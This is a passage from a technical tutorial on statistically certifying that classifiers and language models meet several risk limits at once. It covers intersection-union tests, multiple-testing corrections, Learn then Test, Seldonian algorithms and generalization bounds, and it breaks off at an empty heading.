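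An acceptable classifier can still fail the test by chance. Suppose each of four hospitals tests 600 sick patients and passes the classifier if it misses at most 60. A classifier with a true miss rate of 10% at every hospital passes at all four in about 8% of draws. With a true miss rate of 9% it passes in 46% of draws, and with 8% in 87%. The hospitals should therefore train for a miss rate some margin below 10%, although the test is valid without that margin.

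### Accepting or rejecting one model

Those 600 patients per hospital are enough if the hospitals only want to accept or reject the classifier. They can test each constraint at the full level δ, and the chance of accepting an unacceptable classifier is still at most δ.

To prove this, call a classifier unacceptable if it misses more than 15% of the sick at one or more hospitals. Suppose it does so at hospital 2. The hospitals accept it only if it passes all four tests, which includes the one at hospital 2. The probability that several events all happen is at most the probability of any one of them, so

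Pr(the classifier passes every test) ≤ Pr(it passes at hospital 2) ≤ δ.

The same argument works whichever limit the classifier violates, and the hospitals don't need to know which one that is. If the classifier violates no limit, accepting it isn't an error.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed this method for deciding whether a product meets several standards. He called it very simple but couldn't find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. Statisticians now call it the intersection-union test. His example is upholstery fabric, which must meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Some measurements are averages, others are counts, and many are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to write down. The test doesn't need one, because the proof uses only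 one standard at a time.

Berger also shows that under mild conditions the chance of wrongly accepting a product can get arbitrarily close to δ. The worst case is a product that only just fails one standard and easily meets all the others. For the hospitals, this is a classifier that misses slightly more than 15% of the sick at one site and almost none at the others. A classifier slightly over the limit at all four sites would pass with probability at most 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, if the samples were independent.

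### Where the argument stops working

The proof requires a single model, fixed before the test. Suppose the hospitals instead test four classifiers and use any that passes. Each classifier violates the limit at a different site and does very well at the others. Each may have a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes can be close to 20%.

Uniform convergence has the same problem on a larger scale. At each hospital, it bounds the probability that some unacceptable classifier in H looks acceptable there. But the misleading classifier at hospital 1 may differ from the one at hospital 2, and training could return either, so the hospitals have to add the four failure probabilities.

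They also have to add up the failure probabilities if they want to publish an upper limit for each hospital, such as 12% at hospital 1 and 9% at hospital 2. Any of the four limits can be wrong, even for an excellent classifier. Dividing δ among them raises the requirement from 600 patients per hospital to 880.

### Exact counts and rare harms

Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use, but its bound is looser than necessary for missed-case rates. The number of misses among N independent patients has a binomial distribution, so the hospitals can calculate exactly how likely a given count would be at a true rate of 15%. With 600 patients, they can allow up to 75 misses instead of 60. If they allow misses in at most 10% of the sample, 160 patients are enough. With 600 patients, they could even certify the original limit of 10% if the classifier missed no more than 47 of them at each site.

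The difference is much larger for rare harms. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system gives a harmful answer to at most 0.1% of requests. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in N requests would be less than 0.999^N, which falls below 5% at N = 2,995. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million requests without a harmful answer, because it allows for the variance of a loss that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a loss that is almost always 0 varies much less.

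Binomial calculations work only for losses of 0 and 1. For harm scores, the developer can use a bound that includes the measured variance V. One version of the empirical Bernstein inequality states that, for losses between 0 and 1,

R_i(h) ≤ R̂_i(h) + √{2V ln(2/δ)/N} + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. When V is small, the tolerance shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, use another test for such losses, which combines inequalities by Hoeffding and Bentkus. The table gives the number of samples that each method needs for one constraint and one model, with δ = 0.05.

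| Method | Losses allowed | To show at most 15% after measuring 10% | To show at most 0.1% after measuring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 1 | 600 | 1,500,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 1 | 560 | 8,600 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0 to 1 | 230 | 2,995 |
| Exact binomial | 0 or 1 | 160 | 2,995 |

One harmful answer raises the last figure from 2,995 to about 4,740, and five raise it to about 10,500. The developer has to decide in advance how large a sample to use and how many harmful answers to allow.

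Student's t-test, which many researchers use for averages, can be badly wrong for rare harms. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains no harmful answer about 37% of the time. The measured variance is then zero, and the t-test gives an upper limit of zero on the rate of harm. The test assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which isn't true when the expected number of harms is this small.

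### Choosing among several candidates

A developer usually has more than one candidate, for example 20 classifiers trained with different margins. The union bound then has to cover the candidates, but still not the constraints. An unacceptable candidate is accepted only if it passes the test for a limit it violates, so testing every constraint at level δ/20 is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 1,200 sick patients per hospital, compared with 1,480 if the developer also divided δ by the number of constraints.

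It helps to express each result as a p-value, the smallest level at which the candidate would pass the test. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a candidate's largest p-value across the constraints is a valid p-value for the candidate as a whole. This is the intersection-union test in another form. If a classifier has p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.020 and 0.0003 at the four hospitals, its overall p-value is 0.020.

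The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, passes every candidate with a p-value of at most δ/K, where K is the number of candidates. Holm's method passes all of these and sometimes more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, passing candidates until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Suppose three candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.020 and 0.040, and δ = 0.05. Bonferroni compares all three with 0.0167 and passes only the first. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass.

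To see why Holm's method is safe, suppose that K_0 of the K candidates are unacceptable. By the union bound, the chance that any of these has a p-value of δ/K_0 or less is at most δ. If none does, then when the method reaches the unacceptable candidate with the smallest p-value, it has passed at most K − K_0 candidates, all acceptable. The threshold is therefore at most δ/K_0, so this candidate fails and the method stops.

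Holm's method can't help if no candidate passes under Bonferroni, because both methods compare the smallest p-value with δ/K. If at least one passes, Holm's method may also pass others that raise fewer false alarms, which would help the hospitals even though they need only one classifier.

Fixed-sequence testing can do better if the developer has a good idea of which candidates are safest. Before looking at the test data, the developer orders the candidates, likely safest first. The developer then tests each one at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. An unacceptable candidate can pass only if the first unacceptable one in the list passes. The ordering fixes which model that is before testing, so the chance that any unacceptable candidate passes is at most δ, however long the list is.

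The hospitals could order their 20 classifiers from the one that flags the most patients to the one that flags the fewest. They would test each in turn on 600 patients per site, stop at the first failure, and use the last one that passed. An early failure would end the procedure even if better candidates came later, so the hospitals can start at several places in the list and divide δ among the starting points.

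### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply these methods to models that are already trained but still have adjustable settings, such as the score above which a classifier flags a patient. Each combination of settings is one candidate. The developer computes a p-value for each candidate and uses a multiple-testing method to decide which ones pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes meets all the limits. The developer can then choose any of them, such as the one with the fewest false alarms in the same data. The false-alarm rate has no guarantee, and the measured rate will probably be slightly too low because the developer used it to choose.

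One experiment controls two risks at once on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten categories. The system either rejects an image as foreign to the dataset or returns a list of possible categories. It was allowed to reject at most 5% of genuine images, and to omit the true category for at most 1% of the images it accepted. The procedure used 8,000 images to choose from about a million pairs of thresholds, with δ = 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it broke a limit 10% of the time, the share that δ permits. The system also rejected over 99% of images from a different dataset, so it didn't meet the limits simply by accepting everything.

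That procedure was sequential graphical testing, which generalises the fixed sequence. Each candidate starts with a share of δ. When a candidate passes, its share moves to its neighbours in a graph the developer drew beforehand. Neighbouring thresholds behave similarly, so a candidate is likely to pass if its neighbour has passed.

In another experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues control three risks for a system that finds, outlines and labels objects in photographs. They report that all three risks stayed within their limits with 3,000 test images and 6,250 combinations of settings. Only the labelling risk came close to its limit, because they chose the settings with the shortest lists of labels before considering the other two risks.

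They also compared their method with uniform convergence over the settings, using a bound with carefully optimised constants. In a simulation with 5,000 data points and 1,000 settings, some settings had a true risk below 0.15. Fixed-sequence testing found acceptable settings at this limit, but Bonferroni and the uniform bound found none. When they raised the limit to 0.20, Bonferroni also found acceptable settings, but the uniform bound still found none. They suggest that the uniform bound does badly because it solves a harder problem than the task requires.

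### Pareto Testing

With several settings and several risks, there may be no obvious order for a fixed sequence. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the held-out data to find one. They proceed as follows:

1. Divide the held-out data into two parts.
2. On one part, find the Pareto front, which consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure.
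3. Still on that part, compute each remaining candidate's largest p-value over the constraints, and sort the candidates from lowest to highest.
4. On the other part, test them in this order, each with the whole of δ, and stop at the first failure.

The order depends only on data that the final test doesn't use, so the fixed-sequence proof applies. The guarantee holds even if the order is poor, though the method is then less likely to find a useful candidate.

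Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested their method by speeding up BERT, a 12-layer language model, on five text-classification tasks. Three thresholds control how many words the model drops, how many of its attention heads it uses, and how early it stops computing, which gives 6,480 combinations. Under Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.10, a Bonferroni correction for all of them would require almost five times as much test data as a single test at the same tolerance. When the researchers limited the loss of accuracy and minimised computation, the models their method selected used the least computation of all the valid methods, on every task and at every limit they tried.

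An experiment on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst category. The worst-category limit was fixed at 15 points, while the average limit ranged from 2.5 to 20. When the average limit was strict, it determined the result, and the loss in the worst category stayed below its limit. As the average limit was relaxed, the worst-category limit determined the result instead. Pareto Testing again found the model that needed the least computation.

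They also tried selecting the combination that needed the least computation among those that met the limit on the sample, without correcting for the number of combinations. On one task, this broke the limit more often than the permitted 10%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a monograph on these methods, likewise reports that conventional tuning broke reliability limits far more often than allowed, while Learn then Test kept to the permitted rate.

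### Algorithms that may return no solution

The methods so far test models that somebody else has trained. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues combine training and testing in one algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user specifies each kind of undesirable behaviour and the largest acceptable probability of getting a model that exhibits it.

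Their basic algorithm splits the data in two. One version uses 20% to choose a candidate model and 80% to test it. Candidate selection searches for the most accurate model that seems likely to pass the test. To judge this, it predicts the size of the test's confidence interval and doubles it, because a model usually looks better on the data used to select it. The safety test then uses the remaining data to compute an upper limit on the undesirable behaviour. If the limit is low enough, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

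The answer "No Solution Found" is useful if the hospitals can fall back on something such as their existing triage procedure. If they need a new classifier immediately, they learn only that the data didn't support one. An algorithm that always returned this answer would satisfy every safety requirement, so Thomas and colleagues also measure how often their algorithms return a model.

They state the guarantee separately for each constraint, with its own failure probability δ_i. The intersection-union argument gives a stronger result. The algorithm returns a candidate only if the candidate passes every test, so the chance of returning a model that violates any constraint is at most the largest δ_i. Their regression algorithm divides δ unnecessarily. It requires the difference between two groups' average prediction errors to lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and it tests each limit with δ/2. A model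 can't violate both limits at once, so testing each with δ would be enough. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, this would reduce the data needed for the same tolerance by 19%.

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the difference between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% confidence. Thomas and colleagues call these versions quasi-Seldonian because they use a t-test, which makes the confidence approximate.

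They then trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials with different amounts of data, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Fairlearn, which is based on the work of Agarwal and colleagues, and another existing fairness method each violated at least one definition. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms usually returned a model, and they lost little accuracy.

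A third application adjusts insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, under the constraint that a new dosing rule must not increase low blood sugar. A standard algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often proposed rules that increased it. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a rule, and it found better rules after one to five months of simulated data.

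### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. In this paper's method, a separate cost model scores how harmful each answer is. The algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the reward subject to a limit on a pessimistic estimate of the average cost. It then accepts the trained model only if the model passes a safety test on held-out prompts.

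To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a permitted failure probability of 10%. The algorithm never returned an unsafe model. Even if the trials were independent, this would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, and they weren't independent because the training sets were resampled from the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one.

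They also compared their method with an earlier one, Safe RLHF, which constrains the average cost but has no final test. They used a larger model, 4,000 held-out samples for the safety test, and five limits on the average cost. Both methods met the three loosest limits, but only the new one met the two strictest. They ran each comparison once.

The certificate covers the average output of the cost model, which may differ from the harm that people would see in the same answers. Many harmless answers can also offset a few very harmful ones in that average. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful answers could have people label a held-out sample and use the exact binomial test. They could add further limits, for example on leaks of private information, without dividing δ if they only want to accept or reject the model. Anyone who can run a model on a held-out sample can apply the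 safety test to it, even if they can't retrain it. This includes models that somebody else has trained, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) objects that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate.

Much of the recent work leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the rule for when it answers. *MultiRisk* (2025) uses a sequence of score thresholds to control several risks, and tests this on harmfulness and uncertainty. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies fixed-sequence testing to 200 possible thresholds, with Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds.

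Some of these methods provide a weaker guarantee that is easily confused with this one. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a model answers a question only if its confidence score is high enough, and aims to give wrong answers to at most 6.5% of all questions. With 300 test questions, the method allows up to 18 wrong answers. This keeps the error rate below 6.5% on average over repeated draws of the test questions, but the threshold chosen from a particular draw may give a higher rate. An exact binomial test of one threshold could allow at most 12 wrong answers to guarantee 6.5% with 95% confidence.

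### Using the same records again

Suppose the classifier fails, and the hospitals keep retraining it and testing it on the same held-out records until a version passes. If every version is unacceptable and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is 64%. Collecting new records for every test doesn't solve this, because each test still gives an unacceptable classifier another chance to pass. The hospitals have to divide δ among the attempts, or use the decreasing shares for an open-ended list if they haven't fixed the number of attempts in advance.

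Reusing the records causes another problem if the developer adjusts the classifier in response to the results. Thomas and colleagues warn that when an algorithm searches for models that look safe on a dataset, the probability that it returns an unsafe one can be as high as δ times the number of possible models. A developer who keeps adjusting a classifier to the held-out results is doing the same kind of search by hand.

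How much repeated testing weakens the guarantee depends on how much the developer learns from each test. Suppose an independent office holds the records and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass. Every earlier report is "fail", so the results give the developer no basis for choosing one replacement over another. The training data and the developer's plans therefore determine the list of candidates in advance. Ten attempts amount to testing ten fixed classifiers, and the union bound covers them by allowing each a failure probability of δ/10.

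If the office also reports the missed-case rates, the next classifier can depend on them. The union bound then has to cover every classifier that the developer might have produced after any series of reports. The table shows how many held-out sick patients are needed per hospital for ten attempts, using Hoeffding's inequality with ε = δ = 0.05.

| Report after each failed test | Possible classifiers over ten attempts | Patients per hospital |
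|---|---|---|
| Only that the classifier failed | 10 | 1,060 |
| Missed-case rates, rounded to whole percentages | about 10⁷² | 33,800 |
| Exact number of misses at each hospital | about 10¹⁷⁷ | 82,000 |

With exact counts, ten attempts require nearly as many records as the VC bound. The larger figures allow for a developer who reacts to the reports in the worst way, and most developers probably do much less harm. But if the developer can read the held-out records, this calculation gives no useful limit, and the hospitals have to go back to a bound that covers all of H.

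A hospital that wants to keep checking a growing sample, and stop when the result looks good, can use a confidence sequence. The sequence's limits hold at every sample size at once with probability at least 1 − δ, but they are wider than those for a single sample size chosen in advance. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to control how often a model gives false answers.

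A confidence sequence for one fixed model doesn't cover later versions of it, because each update can change the distribution of scores that the sequence relied on. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) makes this point about language models that keep learning after deployment.

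## Large neural networks and broken assumptions

The VC figures so far are for linear classifiers with d = 21. The hospitals might prefer a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass weighted sums to one another. In the most common kind, a ReLU network, each unit outputs its sum if positive and zero otherwise. A held-out test works the same way for a network as for a linear classifier, but a VC bound on the training data no longer gives a usable number.

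### The VC bound for a million weights

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers is of order WL ln W, unless there are nearly as many layers as weights. Depth matters because a single weight can store several labels. The proof constructs a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights and uses its later layers to read out the right digit for each input. With a million weights and at most ten layers, this construction can store 12 labels in each of about 906,000 weights, so the VC dimension is at least 10.9 million. The paper also gives an explicit upper limit on the VC dimension, which is 117 million for an ordinary network with 20 inputs and nine hidden layers of 350 units (about 990,000 weights).

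At ε = δ = 0.05, the VC bound requires about 43 billion sick patients from one hospital if d is 10.9 million, and about 470 billion if d is 117 million. Even the lower figure is more than five times the number of people alive. If d is 10.9 million and there are fewer than about 29 million patients, the tolerance exceeds 100 percentage points, and the bound is vacuous because it holds for any classifier.

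Dividing δ differently among the hospitals doesn't help. With 20 million sick patients per hospital, the tolerance is 112 percentage points whether a hospital gets all of δ or a millionth of it, because the term with d adds about 25 million to the numerator of the bound and ln(4/δ) adds at most 18.

A bound based on the number of bits that store the network requires a tenth as many patients as the VC bound. A million 32-bit weights make ln|H| about 22 million, so the formula for a finite class requires 4.4 billion patients, which is still more than any hospital has.

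### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that points to a deeper problem than loose constants. The researchers trained networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million weights fitted all the random labels, but it was right on only about 10% of test images, which is chance for ten categories. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted all of them and classified 86% to 89% of test images correctly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels without any adjustment to the training settings.

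A bound that depends only on the model class and the sample size must hold for both true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is 90 percentage points, so no such bound for this network and 50,000 images can be below 90 points. Rademacher complexity doesn't give a better bound, because it measures how well the model class can fit random signs.

Standard techniques for discouraging overfitting don't explain the difference between the two cases. Without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), test accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out a problem with another possible explanation, that training effectively searches only a simple part of the class. Random labels should then lead to high training error, and they don't. *From Approximation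 to Emergence* concludes that bounds based on architecture alone are too weak, and that useful ones must also account for things such as the data, the training algorithm or how far the network can be compressed.

Memorisation also undermines training under constraints. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can produce any labels for n different points with k inputs each. Memorising the linear example's five samples of 86,500 patients each would take about 865,000 weights. A network of that size could flag every sick patient in the data and no healthy ones, so all four measured missed-case rates would be zero. The Lagrange multipliers would then fall to zero and the constraints would stop influencing training, even though the true rates could still be far above 10%.

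### The dispute over uniform convergence

After these experiments, many researchers tried to apply uniform convergence to a smaller class, containing only the networks that training is likely to return. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that the resulting bounds can grow with more data. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but made two prominent bounds almost five times larger, because the bounds depend on the size of the weights, which grew with the sample size.

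They then constructed a problem in which even the smallest possible class doesn't help. Each record has a few informative measurements and a very large number of noisy ones. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step per record. Its score for a record is the sum of two parts:

- The informative measurements contribute 4 points towards the correct answer.
- The noisy measurements contribute almost nothing for a new record, but about 32 points towards the correct answer for a training record, because the weights contain a copy of that record's own noise.

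The classifier therefore has no training errors and almost no test errors. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training sample changes the noisy part to −32 and the total to about −28, so the classifier gets every record wrong. Since the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original.

Almost every classifier that training might return has a sample on which its measured error is 100%, even though its true error is close to zero. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a set of samples with total probability δ, but it must exclude the same set for all classifiers, not a different bad sample for each one. The tolerance is therefore nearly 1, even if the class contains only classifiers that training returns and that have very low true error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units.

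The result is less damaging to certification than it sounds. In the bad samples the measured error is far too high, which is harmless here because the hospitals only need to know that the true rate isn't much worse than the measured one. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover one-sided bounds, but add that existing techniques are hard to make truly one-sided. The theorem also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

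Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the method can still do part of the work. They compare the trained model ĥ with a surrogate Q, a related model from a simpler class, and split the gap into three parts:

R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ) = [R(ĥ) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(ĥ)].

Uniform convergence bounds the middle part, and other arguments bound the rest. For linear regression with more weights than records, the surrogate is the model that training would have produced if the labels had contained no noise. In an example modelled on that of Nagarajan and Kolter, discarding a few bits of information about the sample gives a suitable surrogate. These surrogates help explain why such models generalise, but a hospital can't calculate the noise-free one because it doesn't know which part of each label is noise.

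The dispute doesn't contradict the theorem that PAC learning of binary classifiers requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem is about learning on every possible population, and that an algorithm can do well on a particular population without uniform convergence.

### Replacing the VC term

The union bound can combine any bounds that have explicit failure probabilities, so another kind of bound can replace the VC bound. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) warns that statements about what happens as the sample grows don't combine in this way when the number of models or constraints grows too.

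Bounds on the expected error give weaker guarantees when several constraints must hold at once. Suppose a theorem shows only that the gap averages 0.1 percentage points in size over repeated draws of the data. By Markov's inequality, the gap is at most 2 points with probability at least 95%. Splitting the 5% failure probability equally among the constraints multiplies this limit by the number of constraints, so with four constraints (δ_i = 0.0125) it rises to 8 points each.

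PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem. van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, describes their main innovation as a continuous version of the union bound. The developer chooses a probability distribution π over the models before seeing the data, like the weights in the Occam's razor bound. Training then returns a second distribution ρ, and the classifier draws a model from ρ for each patient. The bound depends on how far ρ has moved away from π:

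KL(ρ‖π) = average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over models h drawn from ρ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

R_i(ρ) ≤ R̂_i(ρ) + √{[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)},

where R_i(ρ) is the average risk of the models drawn from ρ. If ρ always picks the same model h, the KL term is ln(1/π(h)), and the result is the Occam's razor bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the PAC-Bayes formula. If KL(ρ‖π) is 1,000, certifying one constraint with a tolerance of 5 percentage points requires about 202,000 sick patients, whatever the size of the network. Certifying four constraints at once requires only about 280 more sick patients per hospital.

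The hospitals can avoid random decisions by taking a majority vote over ρ. The vote misses a patient only if at least half of the models, by weight, miss that patient, so its missed-case rate is at most twice the random classifier's. To guarantee a rate of at most 15% for the vote, the hospitals would have to guarantee at most 7.5% for the random classifier.

This doesn't work for the difference between two groups' rates, because the models' biases can cancel out in the average, as in the earlier example of two classifiers that each do badly at a different hospital. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives separate upper and lower bounds for a single majority vote and uses them as the training objective.

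Bastian and colleagues' union bound gives δ/2 to the overall error and δ/8 to each of four one-sided bounds on the groups' rates. Since their basic inequality holds in both directions at once, three shares of δ/3 would be enough, though the improvement would be tiny. They report that the bounds are tight in experiments on datasets such as Adult and COMPAS. Their models combine the votes of simple rules that each compare one measurement with a threshold, so the experiments don't show that the method works for large networks.

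### Compression and the best recent results

If a developer can describe the trained model in b bits, using a code fixed in advance, the finite-class argument gives a tolerance of √{[b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/(2N)}. With 86,400 sick patients from each of four hospitals and a tolerance of 5 points, the description can be at most about 617 bits long, which is enough for only 19 weights of 32 bits each. A large network would therefore need drastic compression.

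A pretrained model makes this easier, because the description only has to cover the changes made with the new data. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply this to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They first train a large update by rewarding correct answers. They then train a second copy of the model to imitate the first through a much smaller update, and round each number in that update to one of five values. By their formula, with 450,000 training prompts and an update of 5,000 bits, the guaranteed accuracy is about 7 percentage points below the accuracy on the training prompts.

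The bounds covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with δ = 0.05. They guaranteed an accuracy 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Compression also reduced accuracy, with the compressed model keeping 84% to 97% of the performance of the larger update.

Guarantees for a whole language model are much looser than guarantees for a small update to one. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a model uses. For Gemma-2B, its upper bound on prediction loss is 13.6 bits, while the measured loss is 6.4 bits and random guessing gives 18.0 bits. For GPT-2 Small, the bound beats random guessing only with the larger of two calibration sets.

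In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound from a network's learned representations instead of its weights. They train a network on four fifths of the data and classify the remaining images by their nearest neighbours in its last hidden layer. They then bound the error of a second network, trained on all the data, by the sum of three quantities: the error of this nearest-neighbour rule, the rule's disagreement with the first network, and the first network's disagreement with the second. The table shows their results alongside two earlier PAC-Bayes results that they list for comparison.

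| Result | Model | Images | Test error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy (2017) | randomised network | MNIST | 2.5% | 17% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) | randomised network | MNIST | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features | ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% |

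The last row is in effect a held-out test on about 10,000 images, since the features came from a model that was already trained. In the other cases, one could count the partly trained network's errors directly on the images left out of its training, without using nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours are useful here mainly for diagnosing why a network generalises.

These results for large models concern accuracy or prediction loss, and none of them bounds a constraint loss. Göring and colleagues state that their certificate doesn't cover fairness, privacy, robustness or safety in deployment. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues would apply to a constraint loss, because it holds for any bounded reward, including one that developers didn't use in training. Certifying four constraints together on the same prompts would add ln 4, or about 1.4, to a complexity term of about 3,500.

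The method of Göring and colleagues is less useful to the hospitals, because it measures the last disagreement on fresh images without labels, but a missed-case rate requires fresh records of patients known to be sick. A hospital with such records can count the final network's misses directly. Held-out data is also hard to improve on for language models. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,096 held-out prompts give a tolerance of 1.9 points, compared with the 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues obtain from hundreds of thousands of training prompts. Their bounds are most useful to developers who can't spare any data for testing.

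### A population that changes

All these guarantees, including those from held-out data, are about the population that supplied the records. Suppose the sick patients at hospital 1 later come from a different population D′. The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "The classifier misses this patient" is one such event, so the missed-case rate can rise by at most that distance. For a loss between 0 and B,

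R_i on D′ ≤ R_i on D_i + B × (total variation distance between D_i and D′).

If the certified miss rate is at most 15% and the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.04, the new miss rate is at most 19%. For example, if a new disease accounts for 4% of sick patients and the classifier misses every case of it, a miss rate of 15% rises to 18.4%. If an attacker can choose the inputs, the distance can be as large as 1, which makes the bound useless.

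The hospitals usually can't estimate this distance for 20 continuous measurements without strong assumptions, so they would do better to keep counting misses in new records. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that their bounds fail on a new kind of task unless the developer has labelled examples of it. Göring and colleagues used labelled images from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of images, to compute a new certificate for that collection, although they describe it as an extension of their original certificate.

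An increase in the share of arriving patients who are sick is harmless if the sick patients are the same kind of people as before, because the missed-case rates stay the same. The four constraints also cover any mixture of the four populations, because the rate in a mixture is at most the highest of the four rates.

The records may also misrepresent the population from the start. If a hospital diagnoses only the patients its current system flags, the sick patients that system misses never enter the data. The measured missed-case rate is likely to be too low, and collecting more records in the same way doesn't correct it.

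### Dependent records

The union bound allows any dependence between the constraints, but Hoeffding's inequality and the VC bound require the records within each sample to be independent. Suppose hospital 1's 600 records come from 60 patients with ten nearly identical visits each. The 60 patient averages are independent, so the hospital can apply Hoeffding's inequality to them. The tolerance for a fixed rule is then 15.8 percentage points instead of 5.

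Ignoring the dependence between a patient's records can produce a false certificate. If the rule has a true missed-case rate of 15% and misses either all ten of a patient's visits or none, it has about an 18% chance of missing at most 60 of the 600 records. If the 600 records were independent, that chance would be below 0.1%.

Repeat visits are easy to identify, but other kinds of dependence are not. If all the records come from one winter, an epidemic or a faulty instrument may have affected thousands of them in the same way. Collecting more records from that winter doesn't make the sample more representative of other winters.

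### Constraints chosen after seeing the data

Suppose a fixed rule has a true miss rate of 10% among sick patients in every group, and a developer tests it on 1,000 separate groups of 50 sick patients. On average, the rule misses nobody in about five of these groups. For a group chosen in advance, no misses among 50 patients would show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5.8%. A developer who picks the five groups afterwards and publishes that limit for each makes five false statements. Searching for the worst group instead overestimates the miss rate. That group will typically have about 13 misses, or 26%, though its true rate is also 10%.

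The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen groups on fresh records, or by listing all 1,000 groups beforehand and dividing δ among them, which requires about 1,980 records per group for a tolerance of 5 points.

The constraint levels are an exception. If the hospitals have divided δ and published an upper limit for every site, a regulator can choose the levels after seeing the limits, because the limits hold whatever the levels are. The levels must be fixed in advance for the accept-or-reject test that gives every constraint the whole of δ. Otherwise, a developer can set each level just high enough for the classifier to pass, and the chance that at least one of four statements is false can approach 4δ.

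### A proxy for the real loss

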